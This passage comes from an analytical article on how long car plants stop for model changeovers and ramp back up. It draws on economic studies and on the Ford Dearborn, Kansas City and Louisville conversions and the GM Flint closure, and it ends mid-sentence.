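The data contain 525 changeover stops, with an average length of 2.9 weeks and a median of two weeks. The stops came about a year apart, so most must have been for a new model year rather than a new body. The average therefore describes the typical 1970s changeover and is a poor guide to how long an all-new car would stop a plant. The sample also leaves out some of the largest conversions, because the researchers dropped a plant once it switched from cars to light trucks.

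Bresnahan and Ramey mainly wanted to know why output varied so much from week to week. For each cause, they built an artificial history in which that cause was absent. To remove changeovers, they assumed that each line had kept running through its changeover stops at the speed and number of shifts of the week before, with no overtime. They rescaled the result to the same average output and compared its variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, with that of the original series:

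*contribution = (original variance − variance without the cause) / original variance*

| Cause removed | Reduction in weekly variance | Reduction in quarterly variance |
|---|---|---|
| Changeover closures | 33.5% | 21.4% |
| Inventory closures | 28.6% | 20.6% |
| Changes in the number of shifts | 25.1% | 40.2% |
| Changes in line speed | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Supply disruptions | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Overtime | 5.8% | 10.9% |

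The columns add up to more than 100 percent because the causes interact. Changeovers matter less over a quarter because a two-week stop removes all of the output in those weeks but only 15 percent of the quarter's output. A shift cut often lasts more than a year, so it has a large effect in both columns.

Changeovers accounted for 33.5 percent of the variation in output, but the share of output lost to them was far smaller. They closed the lines on roughly 5 percent of working days, but each closure cut output from its normal level to zero, and variance gives extra weight to such large swings. The estimate also depends on which plants are included. At six plants where schedules could be matched to actual production, removing changeovers reduced weekly variance by only 20.2 percent. Those plants had more strikes than average.

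### Changeovers that lasted longer when sales were slow

The length of a changeover closure does not show how long the work took. Bresnahan and Ramey noticed that changeovers tended to be very quick in years of high demand, with some taking only a weekend. When demand was low, closures for slow-selling models seemed to last considerably longer. They concluded that some closures recorded as changeovers were partly inventory adjustments.

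Union contracts gave companies a reason to keep plants closed. If a plant opened for only part of a week, the company had to pay workers with at least a year's service 80 percent of their wages for the hours they fell short of 40. If the plant closed for the whole week, the company paid them no wages, although it helped finance their unemployment benefits.

If the work on the hatchback line takes seven working days, a plant that closes on a Monday could reopen on Wednesday of the following week. Each worker would then work 24 hours that week and be paid for those hours plus 80 percent of the other 16, a total of 36.8 hours' pay. If dealers already have too many hatchbacks, the company can save that money by keeping the plant closed until the next Monday. The changeover will then be recorded as ten working days, three more than the work required.

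This explains why a company might extend a stop but not how often companies did so. Bresnahan and Ramey say they believe companies extended stops, but individual cases are hard to tell apart, so they kept the two categories as reported. For engineers who want to know how fast a changeover could be, stops in years of strong sales are more useful, because every closed day then meant lost sales.

A changeover can look shorter than it was if part of the work was done during a holiday. Ramey and Vine (2004), in *Tracking the Source of the Decline in GDP Volatility*, note that changeovers often take place during a summer vacation and that extended Christmas holidays often conceal inventory adjustments. They add that the Christmas 1982 holiday lasted almost until February in many plants.

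Suppose two plants each need 12 working days to change over. One does 10 days of the work during its summer vacation, and its record shows two days of changeover. The other starts after the vacation, finishes in 12 days and stays closed for another eight because sales are slow, so its record shows 20 days of changeover.

### Shorter changeovers in the 1990s

Ramey and Vine extended the data to 103 American and Canadian plants that built cars or light trucks for General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. They compared 1972–1983 with 1990–2001 and again left out permanent and extended closures.

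| Share of days closed | 1972–1983 | 1990–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Model changeovers | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Inventory adjustments | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Supply disruptions | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Holidays | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Total | 15.0% | 14.4% |

Changeover downtime fell from about 11 days a year to six, out of 260 working days. Its contribution to the weekly variance of output fell from 31.1 to 20.3 percent. Ramey and Vine see this as evidence of better changeover methods. The industry introduced weekend changeovers in the 1970s. In the 1990s it introduced rolling changeovers, in which a plant phases in the new model while still building the old one.

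But changeover closures fell by 2.0 percentage points while holidays rose by 1.9. If plants were doing more of their changeover work during longer holidays, the work itself may have shrunk much less than the table suggests. Contracts with more days off would produce the same rise in holidays, and the totals are consistent with both explanations. In *Declining Volatility in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, a later paper on the same plants, Ramey and Vine (2005) avoided part of this problem by removing annual summer shutdowns before comparing the causes of changes in monthly output.

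Stronger demand could also have shortened the stops, since companies had less reason to extend them. But inventory closures, which let plants work off unsold stock, hardly changed between the two periods, so demand probably explains only part of the decline.

Smaller annual model changes, which give a plant little reason to close, are another likely cause. Ramey and Vine's averages combine these minor changes with new bodies, so they cannot show how much each contributed. Swings in truck production around the model-year changeover grew as companies sold more trucks as passenger vehicles, the opposite of what smaller changes would suggest.

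As annual stops become rarer, a yearly average becomes a worse guide to any particular launch. A plant that closes for changeover only once every six years, for seven weeks, averages 1.2 weeks a year. That matches the average for the 1990s, but a manager who used it to plan a launch would allow almost six weeks too little downtime.

### The closure at Flint

It may be hard to tell from a company's announcement whether a plant closure counts as changeover downtime. General Motors scheduled its plant in Flint, Michigan, which builds heavy-duty Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra pickups, to close on December 24, 2025, and restart on January 26, 2026. In a statement quoted by Carscoops, the company attributed the "extended holiday downtime" to "planned maintenance and project work" but did not describe the project.

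*GM Plans Longer Than Usual Holiday Closures at Multiple Plants* (Pierce, 2025) reported Flint Assembly's restart date on December 18, before the plant closed. CBT News later gave the same date in *GM extends Flint Assembly shutdown through Jan. 26*. "Extends" makes sense there only in comparison with a normal holiday, though it may give the impression that the work had overrun.

The Flint closure covered 23 weekdays. If the ordinary holiday would have ended on January 2, eight of those days were holiday and the other 15 were additional. Changeover downtime was then between zero and 15 days, depending on what the project was and whether the project or the maintenance kept the plant closed. Work that crews did for a new model over Christmas would not count, because the plant would have built no trucks on those days anyway.

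Observers disagreed about the reason. Pierce mentioned speculation about a new engine, which General Motors had not confirmed. S&P Global's *General Motors announces extended production halt at Flint and Bowling Green plants* linked the closure to declining sales and rising inventories. That explanation seems to fit Bowling Green, Kentucky, better, because the Corvette plant there closed for about four weeks instead of the usual two while thousands of Corvettes were unsold.

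Later statements make low demand a less likely explanation for Flint. On an April call with investors (*$GM General Motors Q1 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026), chief executive Mary Barra said GM had begun the year with lean inventory in the United States and had planned downtime in North America in the first quarter to install tooling for its next full-size pickups. IndustryWeek's *GM Looks to Boost Inventory of Full-Size Pickups* (2026) reports that she expected production of the new trucks to start increasing in the third quarter. According to Supply Chain Digital's *What was the Decision Behind GM Idling Workers at EV Plant?*, Flint was due to run six days a week from June because of strong demand.

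Barra's account is consistent with a closure that was at least partly for a changeover. But she did not name Flint in her opening remarks, and General Motors also builds full-size pickups at other plants. The six-day schedule began months after the closure, so it is weak evidence about demand in January. The 15 extra days should be left out of any average of changeover times unless the company says what the crews installed and how long it took.

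## The work in a stopped plant and what sets its length

A plant that stops for a new model can reopen only after crews finish the longest chain of dependent work, but the company decides how much of that work to leave for the stop. In 2014 Ford took about four weeks to tear out and rebuild the body shop at its truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, stopped in December 2025 and is not due to build trucks for customers until 2027. Ford is replacing more of the plant at Louisville, and it had less reason to hurry there.

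### From removal to trial bodies

Suppose the hatchback plant needs a new body shop and some new conveyors in final assembly. Workers can start removing the old equipment before the last old car is finished, because the start of the line empties first. Torque News reports that a crew at Dearborn followed the last truck down the line. Electricians cut the power to each area and lock the switches so nobody can turn it back on. Pipefitters drain the cooling water and release the compressed air. Riggers, who move heavy machinery, then unbolt the robots and conveyors and take them to the loading docks.

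Crews work on the floor next, because new machines rarely stand exactly where the old ones did. Welding robots need a stiff, level base, and lifts and some conveyors need pits. Workers break out the old concrete, lay steel reinforcement and pour new concrete. Engineers usually specify concrete by its strength after 28 days. Adding workers does not make it harden faster, but fast-setting mixes let crews bolt equipment down sooner.

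Steelworkers put up the trusses that carry overhead conveyors, lights and cables. They try to finish an area before anyone installs robots there, because their lifts need open floor and nobody can safely work under a suspended load. Electricians then run power and network cables, while pipefitters connect air and cooling water for the welding guns.

Crews can then set the robots and fixtures in place. They measure each fixture with a laser instrument and adjust it until it is within a few tenths of a millimeter of its planned position. Programmers write most of the robots' paths at a desk beforehand, and those paths are correct only if the robots and fixtures are in their planned positions.

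Before any robot runs at full speed, technicians check that the gates and emergency stops work. International safety rules limit a robot arm to 250 mm a second while somebody is working inside the fence, so the first tests are slow. Commissioning starts with single sensors and motors, then moves to one robot, a cell of several robots and finally the whole line. Some faults appear only at that last stage, such as when a station works on its own but stops the line because the next station never sends the signal that a body has left.

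Engineers build trial bodies to test the equipment with real panels. If a door opening is 1 mm too narrow, the cause may be a fixture, a panel or the order of the welds, and they may need several bodies to find out which. Operators can learn their individual jobs elsewhere, but they can practice together at line speed only when the line runs.

| Step | Has to wait for | Competes with other steps for |
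|---|---|---|
| Removal | The last old body to pass; power off | Loading docks, aisles, riggers |
| Floors and foundations | An empty area | Floor space |
| Overhead steel and conveyors | A floor that can carry lifts | The space beneath, cranes |
| Power and networks | Supports for the cables | Electricians |
| Robots and fixtures | Hardened concrete | Riggers, aisles |
| Safety checks | Power, fences and gates | Electricians, controls engineers |
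| Commissioning | Safety checks in that cell | Controls engineers |
| Trial bodies | Every station on the body's route | Running time on the line |
| Group practice for operators | A line that runs steadily | Running time on the line |

These rules apply to each area, so different areas can be at different steps. Suppose removal takes four weeks, installation eight and commissioning four. If each trade finishes the whole body shop before the next one enters, the work takes 16 weeks. If managers instead divide the shop into four equal sections, installers can start on the first section after one week. They then work for eight weeks without a break, and technicians commission the last section in week ten, so the same crews finish six weeks sooner.

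Installation is now the bottleneck. Doubling the number of installers would cut the ten weeks to six, while doubling the number of removal workers would save only half a week. In practice, the extra installers would save less than four weeks, because installers share aisles and lifts and get in each other's way. The plant also can't complete its first body until the last section is ready, however early the others are finished.

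### Louisville, stripped to the walls

Ford's Louisville plant covers 3 million square feet and used to build two SUVs, the Ford Escape and Lincoln Corsair. Kothari (2025), in *Ford’s Historic Louisville Assembly Plant To Shut Down For EV Transformation*, gave December 17, 2025 as the planned last day of work. The plant's next product is the Fathom, a midsize electric pickup.

Crews emptied the building in weeks. Ford (2026) said in an August update that only the shell remained by February 2026. Crews removed nearly 25,000 gross tons of scrap metal in 2,618 truckloads, about 9.5 tons a load. If all of it left between December 17 and the end of February, an average of 36 loaded trucks left the site each day.

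They then poured 230,000 square feet of concrete for the new final assembly equipment, about 8 percent of the plant's floor area. They used nearly 700 miles of welding wire to stabilize the new overhead trusses, and final assembly now has 17,000 feet of conveyor. The number of Wi-Fi access points rose from 385 to 1,080, partly so that operators can check a truck's electronics as it moves through the plant. Ford also planned to extend the building by 52,000 square feet, according to REBusinessOnline's *Ford Motor Co. to Invest $5B at Manufacturing Plants in Kentucky, Michigan*.

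Ford had to replace so much of final assembly because it changed the order in which workers build the vehicle. On a normal line, workers climb in and out of a complete body shell. *Ford Fathom on Track* (Newcomb, 2026) describes an "assembly tree" with one branch for the front of the truck, another for the rear and a third for the battery, which forms the floor and carries the seats. Workers join these sections after most of the components are installed. *Ford casts 5,000 'unicastings' for Fathom EV truck in Tesla-style shift* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the front and rear each use one large aluminum casting, and that the two castings replace 146 parts. Conveyors that carried complete shells past every worker were of little use for building the truck in sections.

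News reports have been unclear about how far the conversion of Ford's Louisville plant has got. On August 13, 2026, Kothari wrote in *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck* that Ford had completed the conversion in less than a year. About an hour later, a note was added above the original wording, which was left unchanged, explaining that Ford had initially said this but had since added that the conversion was still under way. In its update, Ford said only that it was on track to begin building prototypes with production-qualified parts in the first quarter of 2027, and that customer vehicles would follow later that year.

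In September, Johnson (2026) made the opposite mistake in *Ford's $30,000 Fathom EV pickup production launch faces uncertainty*, describing the first-quarter target for prototypes as the start of production and writing that it was in doubt. Chief executive Jim Farley had said that Ford had not yet "landed the plane" on mass production and that launching on time would take great effort, but he gave no new date.

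Later reports show that work on the truck's parts was catching up with work on the building. By late October Ford had made more than 5,000 of the large castings in nearby Shelbyville and was sending castings to Louisville for process testing and prototype builds. Lee (2026) reports in *Ford Built 5,000 Fathom Castings, But None Will Reach Customers* that all of them are for prototypes. At two castings per truck, they would be enough for 2,500 trucks. An ordinary program has only a few hundred test vehicles, so Ford was probably using many of the castings only to adjust the casting process. On November 18, Ford (2026) announced that the first battery cells from its new Michigan plant were on their way to Louisville for prototypes.

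### Installation or waiting?

These dates divide the Louisville stop into four periods. Ford has published exact dates for few of the events, so most of the lengths are ranges.

| Period | Length | Work known to fall in it |
|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2025 to February 2026 | 7 to 10 weeks | Removal |
| February to August 13, 2026 | 5½ to 6½ months | Concrete, overhead steel, conveyors, networks |
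| August 13, 2026 to the first prototypes | 4½ to 7½ months | Remaining conversion work, process testing, perhaps waiting |
| First prototypes to first customer truck | Up to about a year | Prototype builds and launch preparation |

By August 13, crews had spent almost eight months on removal and installation. That will be half of the 15½-month stop if Ford builds the first customer truck in April 2027, or a third of the stop if it builds that truck in December 2027. These shares are minimums because some installation took place after August.

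Before Ford had named the new vehicle, union representatives told WDRB, a Louisville television station, that the plant would close for eight to ten months, which suggests how long the physical work might take. Counted from December 17, that period would have ended between mid-August and mid-October 2026, 2½ to 7½ months before the first prototypes. If the forecast was right, Ford either spent the months in between on commissioning or had the plant ready before the truck. If the conversion grew after the forecast, those months may have gone to extra installation.

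Ford seems to have planned for the truck and the plant to be ready at about the same time. In August 2025, four months before the stop, a Kentucky Governor's Office release, *Gov. Beshear Joins Ford Motor Co. To Announce Kentucky’s Third-Largest Economic Development* (2025), gave the second quarter of 2027 as the expected completion date for the new "EV platform". The release also uses "platform" for the production system, so the date could refer to the vehicle, the plant or both. But a plant completed in August 2026 would still have had no cells from Michigan until November. Kothari, in *Ford Fathom’s LFP Batteries Begin Production In Michigan*, reports that these production-grade batteries go into prototypes first and that full-scale manufacturing begins in 2027.

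Faster installation alone would therefore probably not have brought the first customer truck forward by as much time as it saved. It would have let Ford start the conversion later and build the old SUVs for longer. But Ford gave up relatively little by stopping early, because Escape sales had been declining and the model was at the end of its life, so Louisville's stop is poor evidence of how fast crews can convert a plant.

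The long stop let Louisville workers spend months practicing the new assembly method at a Ford center in Allen Park, Michigan, while crews rebuilt their plant. Ford used their comments to improve the assembly jobs. WDRB reports that the union had secured full employment for its skilled trades during the conversion, but about 2,300 production workers faced layoffs.

### Dearborn in four, eight or eleven weeks

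Ford needed to keep the stop at Dearborn short because it was selling at least 60,000 F-150 pickups a month, and only one other plant, in Kansas City, built them. The 2015 truck had an aluminum body, which workers join with rivets and adhesive instead of the spot welds used on steel. In Automotive News, Wernie quotes an analyst who had heard that Ford needed to significantly alter every piece of equipment that touches the body.

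The last steel truck left the line at about 1:30 a.m. on Saturday, August 23, 2014, according to *Ford races to rebuild truck plant for aluminum F-150* (Priddle, 2014). About 1,500 skilled workers and contractors then worked around the clock, stripping the body shop and installing new equipment one section at a time, much as in the hatchback example. Bruce Hettle, Ford's head of manufacturing in North America, told Michigan Public (2014) that more than 1,100 truckloads of new equipment would arrive in the first week. That is about one every nine minutes, day and night, so the loading docks and nearby roads needed a separate schedule.

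Hettle said that such a changeover would normally take 16 weeks and that Ford would do it in eight. Longer hours could account for much of the difference, since four weeks of round-the-clock work contain 672 hours, about as many as 17 weeks of one shift at 40 hours a week. However, few companies would limit crews to one shift even in an ordinary changeover.

His eight weeks cover more than the rebuilding of the body shop and less than the whole interruption to sales. The three common ways of counting give very different results:

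| What the count covers | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Body-shop removal and installation | Late August to about September 22 | 4 weeks |
| The planned changeover | August 23 to October 20, when construction was due to end | 8 weeks |
| Changeover downtime | August 23 to November 11, when the first new truck left the line | 11½ weeks |

Assembly's *Quick-Change Artists Transform Ford Body Shop* confirms the four weeks. The November date comes from IndustryWeek's *Ford* (2014), which reported on a media event held that day. Ford may have started regular production before the event, so the downtime could be slightly shorter than 11½ weeks. If Hettle's 16 weeks would also have ended with the first saleable truck, Ford saved four or five weeks rather than eight.

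Two production crews were due back on September 22, while construction continued, and they started with pre-production trucks. A third was due on October 20. *Ford Adds 850 Jobs to Build New F-150* (Pope, 2014) reported on October 13 that new workers were already training in the plants. Operators and installers therefore shared the building for weeks, which would have been hard to arrange if every shop had been under construction.

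The money at stake explains the effort. Dearborn and Kansas City together could build 700,000 trucks a year, so a plant with half that capacity would build about 54,000 fewer trucks if it stopped for eight weeks. Some analysts put Ford's profit at up to $10,000 a truck, according to Wernie. At that profit, eight extra weeks could have cost Ford as much as $540 million, more than the $359 million it invested in the Dearborn plant. The actual loss would have been smaller, because some buyers would have waited or bought a truck from Kansas City.

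### How long the second plant took

Ford's *Kansas City Assembly Plant Comes on Line as Second U.S. Factory* says the company spent 13 weeks upgrading the plant, "similar to the work Dearborn Truck Plant received". Hettle had expected a shorter changeover than Dearborn's, and the job should have been easier because Ford had already tested many of the processes there.

A complete stop of 13 weeks does not fit the other dates. Ford planned to build the old truck at Kansas City until the end of 2014, and Fortune (2015) reports that production of the new one began there on Friday, March 13, 2015. That leaves about ten weeks. Crews may have done some of the work before the stop, or production of the old truck may have ended in mid-December. The figure in the release may also be an older one used incorrectly, because Ford had once announced 13 weeks as the combined closure of the Dearborn and Kansas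 City plants. If Dearborn was to use eight of those weeks, Kansas City would have had five.

Ten weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for Kansas City, but it can't be used to measure how much Ford learned from doing the job twice. It is only a week or so shorter than Dearborn's 11½ weeks, and the date when production of the old truck ended is uncertain by at least that much.

### What each plant kept

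The amount of equipment that a plant keeps explains part of the difference between weeks and months.

| | Dearborn, 2014 | Kansas City, 2015 | Louisville, 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime | About 11½ weeks | About 10 weeks | At least 15 months if Ford's plan holds |
| Body shop | Replaced, with 500 robots | Replaced, with more than 500 robots | Removed |
| Final assembly | Mostly kept; main changes made before the stop | Adapted for new features | Replaced |
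| Paint shop | Mostly kept; main changes made before the stop | Updated | No details published |
| Old model during the stop | Still built at Kansas City | Already replaced by Dearborn's new truck | Ended |

Ford also installed new press lines around Dearborn, as well as equipment for heat treatment and aluminum recycling, according to Automotive Fleet. Crews can install such equipment in other buildings without delaying the assembly plant if it is ready when the plant needs panels.

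Much of the reported work at Louisville was in final assembly, the shop Ford disturbed least at Dearborn. In February, Ford described the building as an empty shell, whereas according to Work Truck's *Ford Fathom Production Takes Shape at Louisville Assembly Plant* (2026), crews had cleared much of the old equipment. Some of it, such as parts of the paint shop, may have stayed.

Removal seems to take weeks even in a large conversion. Tesla took out its Model S and Model X assembly lines at Fremont, California, in 46 days, according to *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* ("Tesla removes the Model S/X lines in 46 days"), a 2026 article from the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網. Ford emptied a much larger area at Louisville in seven to ten weeks.

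Tesla wants to build humanoid robots in the space, so Fremont is not a changeover from one car to another, but the early work of clearing the building was the same. Crews broke up concrete pits and took out robots and conveyors. The article describes the site as fully prepared for production that could begin in late July, yet it also reports that workers were laying reinforcing steel in July. Builders lay that steel before they pour a floor, so most of the installation in that area was still to come.

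### Moving work out of the stop

Carmakers can shorten downtime by doing part of the work while the old model is still in production, or by doing it somewhere else.

At Dearborn, Ford installed the main changes in the paint shop and final assembly before it built the last steel truck. It also built test bodies for a year at three other sites in southeast Michigan. Workers then took apart the machinery from those sites and shipped it to Dearborn, so the plant received equipment that had already joined aluminum bodies. This let Ford deal with many of the faults before the plant stopped, but not all of them, because crews had to anchor, align and connect everything again. Joe Hinrichs, who ran Ford's business in the Americas, said during the rebuilding that nobody would know exactly where the project stood until they switched on the new body shop.

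A carmaker with enough space can build a new body shop beside the old one. Crews install and commission it while the plant keeps working, so the plant only has to stop while they connect the new shop to the paint shop and change final assembly. The carmaker must pay for a second set of equipment and a building to put it in. When the old shop closes, its space becomes available for the following model. A new shop next door would have avoided most of Dearborn's four-week rebuild, but Ford would have needed room for another 500 robots and a route for bodies to reach the existing paint shop.

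Flexible body shops reduce the amount of work instead, because the plant mainly needs new fixtures and programs. Suppose the hatchback's body line has 40 stations and eight crews. If each crew needs four days to rebuild a station with fixed tooling, the work takes 20 days. If technicians align each station's new fixture elsewhere and a crew can swap it in within half a day, the work takes 2½ days. Both cases also require time for commissioning and trial bodies.

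Flexibility has limits, because engineers have to decide in advance what the equipment will need to handle. A robot can switch between two steel hatchbacks of similar size, but a longer car may not fit the conveyor. A new material can also require different equipment. At Dearborn, reprogramming the spot-welding robots would not have enabled them to rivet, so trucks arrived in late August and took away nearly 300 robots. Ford could redeploy some of them at other plants.

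Work during holidays does not reduce planned production. A two-week Christmas closure contains 336 hours if crews work around the clock, just over eight 40-hour weeks, but they must finish before the plant has to run again. They can replace one section of conveyor in that time, but a half-built body shop would keep the plant closed in January. Companies therefore need to divide a large conversion into stages and leave the plant able to run after each one, as Magna Steyr did over several weekends.

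During a phased, or rolling, changeover, the plant needs fixtures and parts for both the old and the new car, and workers have to switch between two sets of instructions. A phased changeover may not save any output. A line that normally builds 500 cars a day loses 7,500 cars whether it stops for 15 working days or runs at half speed for 30. But with the slower method, dealers continue to receive cars, workers are still paid, and engineers can correct faults before most of the output depends on the new equipment.

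A second plant building the same model protects sales but doesn't shorten the stop. Kansas City built steel F-150s while Dearborn was closed, and by the time Kansas City stopped, Dearborn was producing the aluminum truck. To do this, Ford had to convert the plants one after the other. Carmakers with only one plant for a model can instead build extra cars beforehand. If dealers sell 400 hatchbacks a day and the plant will close for 30 selling days, they need 12,000 more cars in stock than usual. The company has to pay to store those cars and may have to discount them if demand falls.

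### Testing the controls before the line exists

Virtual commissioning moves some of the debugging to a computer. A body line depends on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read sensors and operate motors, clamps and valves. Engineers connect the control program to a simulated line. When the program sends a command to close a clamp, the simulated clamp moves and the simulation returns the signal a real sensor would send.

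Engineers can run the program on an ordinary computer early in the project. Later they can run it on the controllers that the plant will install, which also tests the controllers' timing and network settings. Either way, they can find a robot that starts too soon, a wrong signal address, or two stations that each wait for the other to move. They can also jam a part or press the emergency stop mid-cycle and check that the line restarts correctly. Some of these tests could cause damage if engineers ran them on real machines.

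A simulation contains only the faults its builders thought to include, and it usually assumes correct wiring, good panels and fixtures in their planned positions. A cable in the wrong socket or dust on an aluminum panel will appear only in the plant. Physical trials catch more of these problems, which is one reason Ford built test bodies for a year even though it could simulate the robots' movements.

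The time virtual commissioning can save depends on how many of the faults are in the control programs. Suppose debugging the hatchback's body line would take eight weeks and involve 400 faults, 240 in the control programs and 160 in the wiring, machines and fixtures. If virtual commissioning finds three-quarters of the program faults, 220 faults remain. If the average time per fault stays the same, debugging in the plant takes 4.4 weeks. Finding every program fault in simulation would still leave 3.2 weeks of work.

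This does not necessarily shorten the stop by 3.6 weeks. If the fixtures for the last section arrive three weeks late, technicians have to wait even if the control programs are perfect. In that case, virtual commissioning saves labor but little time. It helps most when the equipment is ready early and the programs are new, as in a plant that installs hundreds of robots at once.

None of the accounts of Dearborn separates the time saved by off-site trials from the time saved by longer shifts or early work in the other shops. Hettle's comparison of 16 weeks with eight combines all of these savings, and the 16 weeks were his estimate for a changeover that never took place. To isolate the effect of virtual commissioning, a company would have to compare similar lines that it debugged with and without a simulation, counting the time from the day crews finished the wiring.

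The model also has to match the line that crews install. If they move a conveyor 300 mm to avoid a roof column, a robot path that was safe in the model may cause a collision. Someone has to measure the finished installation and correct the model, and that work falls in the last weeks of the stop, when controls engineers are busiest.

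## The launch curve

The launch curve is the path of output from SOP to the planned full rate. It usually starts low, even when every machine is in place. In November 2025, Rivian (2025) reported that it had installed and powered on the body-shop lines for its R2 electric SUV in Normal, Illinois. It began building R2s for sale in April 2026, and in the third quarter of that year it was probably still making them at 25% of the planned rate or less.

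### Why a finished plant starts slowly

Unless an assembly line has room to store cars between stations, one stopped station soon stops the others. Suppose the hatchback's line has 100 stations, and each station loses 2.4 minutes in an eight-hour shift, so each works 99.5 percent of the time. If the stoppages are independent and there is no storage, the whole line runs 0.995^100, or 61 percent, of the time. To get the line to 90 percent, engineers have to cut the loss at each station to about 30 seconds a shift. Many of the faults that cause these stoppages don't show up in pilot builds. For example, cooling water that is sufficient for ten bodies an hour may let the welding guns overheat at 60.

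Missing parts have a similar effect. If the plant depends on 300 suppliers and each has a 99.9 percent chance of delivering enough parts on a given day, all 300 deliver enough on only 74 percent of days. RJ Scaringe, Rivian's chief executive, said on the company's second-quarter earnings call (Rivian, 2026) that hundreds of suppliers have to increase output together and that the slowest one limits the plant. Rivian therefore started with one shift and sent staff to work at its suppliers.

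Operators also need practice. In the pilot builds they may have done a job a few dozen times, with time to stop and ask questions. At 60 cars an hour, they do it more than 400 times a shift, and anyone who falls behind either stops the line or lets an unfinished car go on to the next station.

The plant must then repair the unfinished and faulty cars. Suppose the hatchback plant can build 1,000 cars a day, but 30 percent of them need repairs and the repair area can handle 150 a day. At full speed, another 150 cars would pile up in the parking lot every day. To avoid this, managers have to hold output to 500 cars a day. They can return to full speed when the share needing repairs falls to 15 percent.

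### What the slow start costs

A simple formula for the launch curve is

*r(t) = R(1 − e^(−t/τ))*

Here *r(t)* is weekly output *t* weeks after the restart, *R* is the full rate and *e* is about 2.718. The time constant *τ* (tau) is the number of weeks the plant takes to reach 63 percent of its full rate.

The gap between the full rate and actual output is *R − r(t)*, or *R × e^(−t/τ)*. Adding up this gap over the whole ramp-up gives the lost output:

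*lost output = ∫₀^∞ R × e^(−t/τ) dt = Rτ*

The loss is therefore the same as if the plant had stayed closed for another *τ* weeks and then restarted at full speed. A plant with a full rate of 5,000 cars a week and a time constant of five weeks loses 25,000 cars of production during the ramp-up.

| Weeks after restart | Weekly output | Share of full rate | Cars lost since restart |
|---|---|---|---|
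| 1 | 910 | 18% | 4,500 |
| 5 | 3,160 | 63% | 15,800 |
| 11.5 | 4,500 | 90% | 22,500 |
| 20 | 4,910 | 98% | 24,500 |

Output reaches 90 percent of the full rate when *e^(−t/τ)* has fallen to 0.1, which takes *τ* × ln 10, or about 2.3 time constants. If the plant also stopped for six weeks, it lost 30,000 cars before it restarted, for a total of 55,000. With *D* as the weeks of downtime, the total is

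*total loss = R(D + τ)*

Adding a week to the time constant therefore reduces output as much as a week of downtime. If managers at the hatchback plant restart a week early by skipping some of the debugging, they gain 5,000 cars, but they lose 10,000 if the remaining faults raise the time constant from five weeks to seven. The company may later recover some of the lost sales by working overtime, if buyers are willing to wait.

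In real launches, many plants build almost nothing for weeks while engineers work on one serious fault, whereas in the formula output rises fastest in the first week. A three-week delay of this kind reduces output by 15,000 cars, the same as three more weeks of downtime.

Output may also rise in steps, because a plant adds a whole shift at a time. If the hatchback plant runs one shift for the first seven weeks, it can't build more than 2,500 cars a week. Even if the second shift learns at the same pace as the first, its late start adds 17,500 cars to the loss. A shortage of one part can hold output level for weeks, and introducing a new version of the car can reduce it. The company may also lower the planned full rate if it finds that it can't sell that many cars.

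### Whether to build, experiment or change the process

Managers can influence the curve by how they use the line. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, Terwiesch and Bohn (2001) modeled learning through deliberate experiments in a plant. Each experiment reduces current production capacity but later raises yield, the share of good products. Car plants repair most of their faulty vehicles, so their yield is best understood as the share of cars that leave the line without needing repairs.

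Suppose 80 percent of hatchbacks are right the first time, and engineers stop the plant for half a day to find out why some tailgates leak. The plant loses 500 cars, of which 400 would have been good. If the result raises the yield to 81 percent, the plant gains 10 good cars a day and makes up the loss in 40 working days. If the model stays in production for five years of 240 working days, the total gain is about 12,000 good cars. Waiting a year to do the experiment would reduce that gain by 2,400.

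This favors experimenting early, but the cars the plant gives up may also be the most valuable then. If a newly launched hatchback earns twice as much profit as it will later, losing 400 good ones at launch costs as much as losing 800 later. Terwiesch and Bohn treat balancing these two effects as a decision that managers must keep revising during the ramp-up.

Running a line more slowly can increase the number of cars it builds right the first time. At 60 cars an hour with 70 percent right the first time, a line produces 42 good cars an hour. At 50 cars an hour, if operators have time to get 90 percent right, it produces 45 and sends only five an hour to the repair area, compared with 18 at the faster speed.

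Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, separate learning from process change. In their terms, a plant learns when it gets better at carrying out the process that its engineers have specified. It changes the process when engineers alter the specification, for example by buying newer equipment. A better specification can lower the cost of each unit, but it also makes some of what people have learned obsolete:

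*change in knowledge = a × learning effort − b × process change*

In this equation, *a* measures how easily the plant learns and *b* measures how much a change disrupts it. Terwiesch and Xu found that postponing changes can be the most profitable policy even if the changes themselves cost nothing. In one of their numerical examples, a plant that starts with little knowledge first puts heavy effort into learning and modifies the process only once yields are satisfactory.

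The case for waiting is strongest when people understand the process poorly at the start, small changes do a lot of damage, learning is difficult, demand grows steeply and the product will be on sale for only a short time. The chipmaker Intel has followed such a policy since about 1991. It uses the same equipment in its volume factories as in the factory where it developed the process, even though this means buying older machines.

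Terwiesch and Xu wrote about chips, disk drives and complex drugs, some of which sell for less than a year. A car stays on sale much longer, so a carmaker has more time to recover the cost of an early change. But the other conditions can all apply to a new body shop, where one altered fixture may shift the panels at every station after it.

The advice from the two models is compatible, because an experiment need not lead to a new process. If the tailgates leak because a clamp has slipped, putting it back restores the process that engineers specified. A new welding sequence that saves four seconds does change the process, but it can wait until output is steady. Other changes can't wait. If the specification allows too little time for a job, workers may never become fast enough through practice alone. A freeze during ramp-up should therefore cover optional improvements but not corrections that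 the plant needs to reach its planned rate.

Terwiesch and Xu also modeled a plant in the pilot stage, before it sells any cars, when only the quality of the process on launch day matters. The best policy in that case is to learn and make changes at a steady pace, so pilot builds are a better time than ramp-up to try optional changes.

### How one plant learned after a redesign

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) follows a car plant through its first year with a redesigned midsize car. The carmaker had also changed the layout of the line, invested heavily in equipment and organized workers into teams. For each of nearly 200,000 cars, the plant's computer system recorded when several hundred operations took place and whether each one went wrong. The researchers measured defects instead of output because the plant often changed its line speed to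 suit demand or the calendar.

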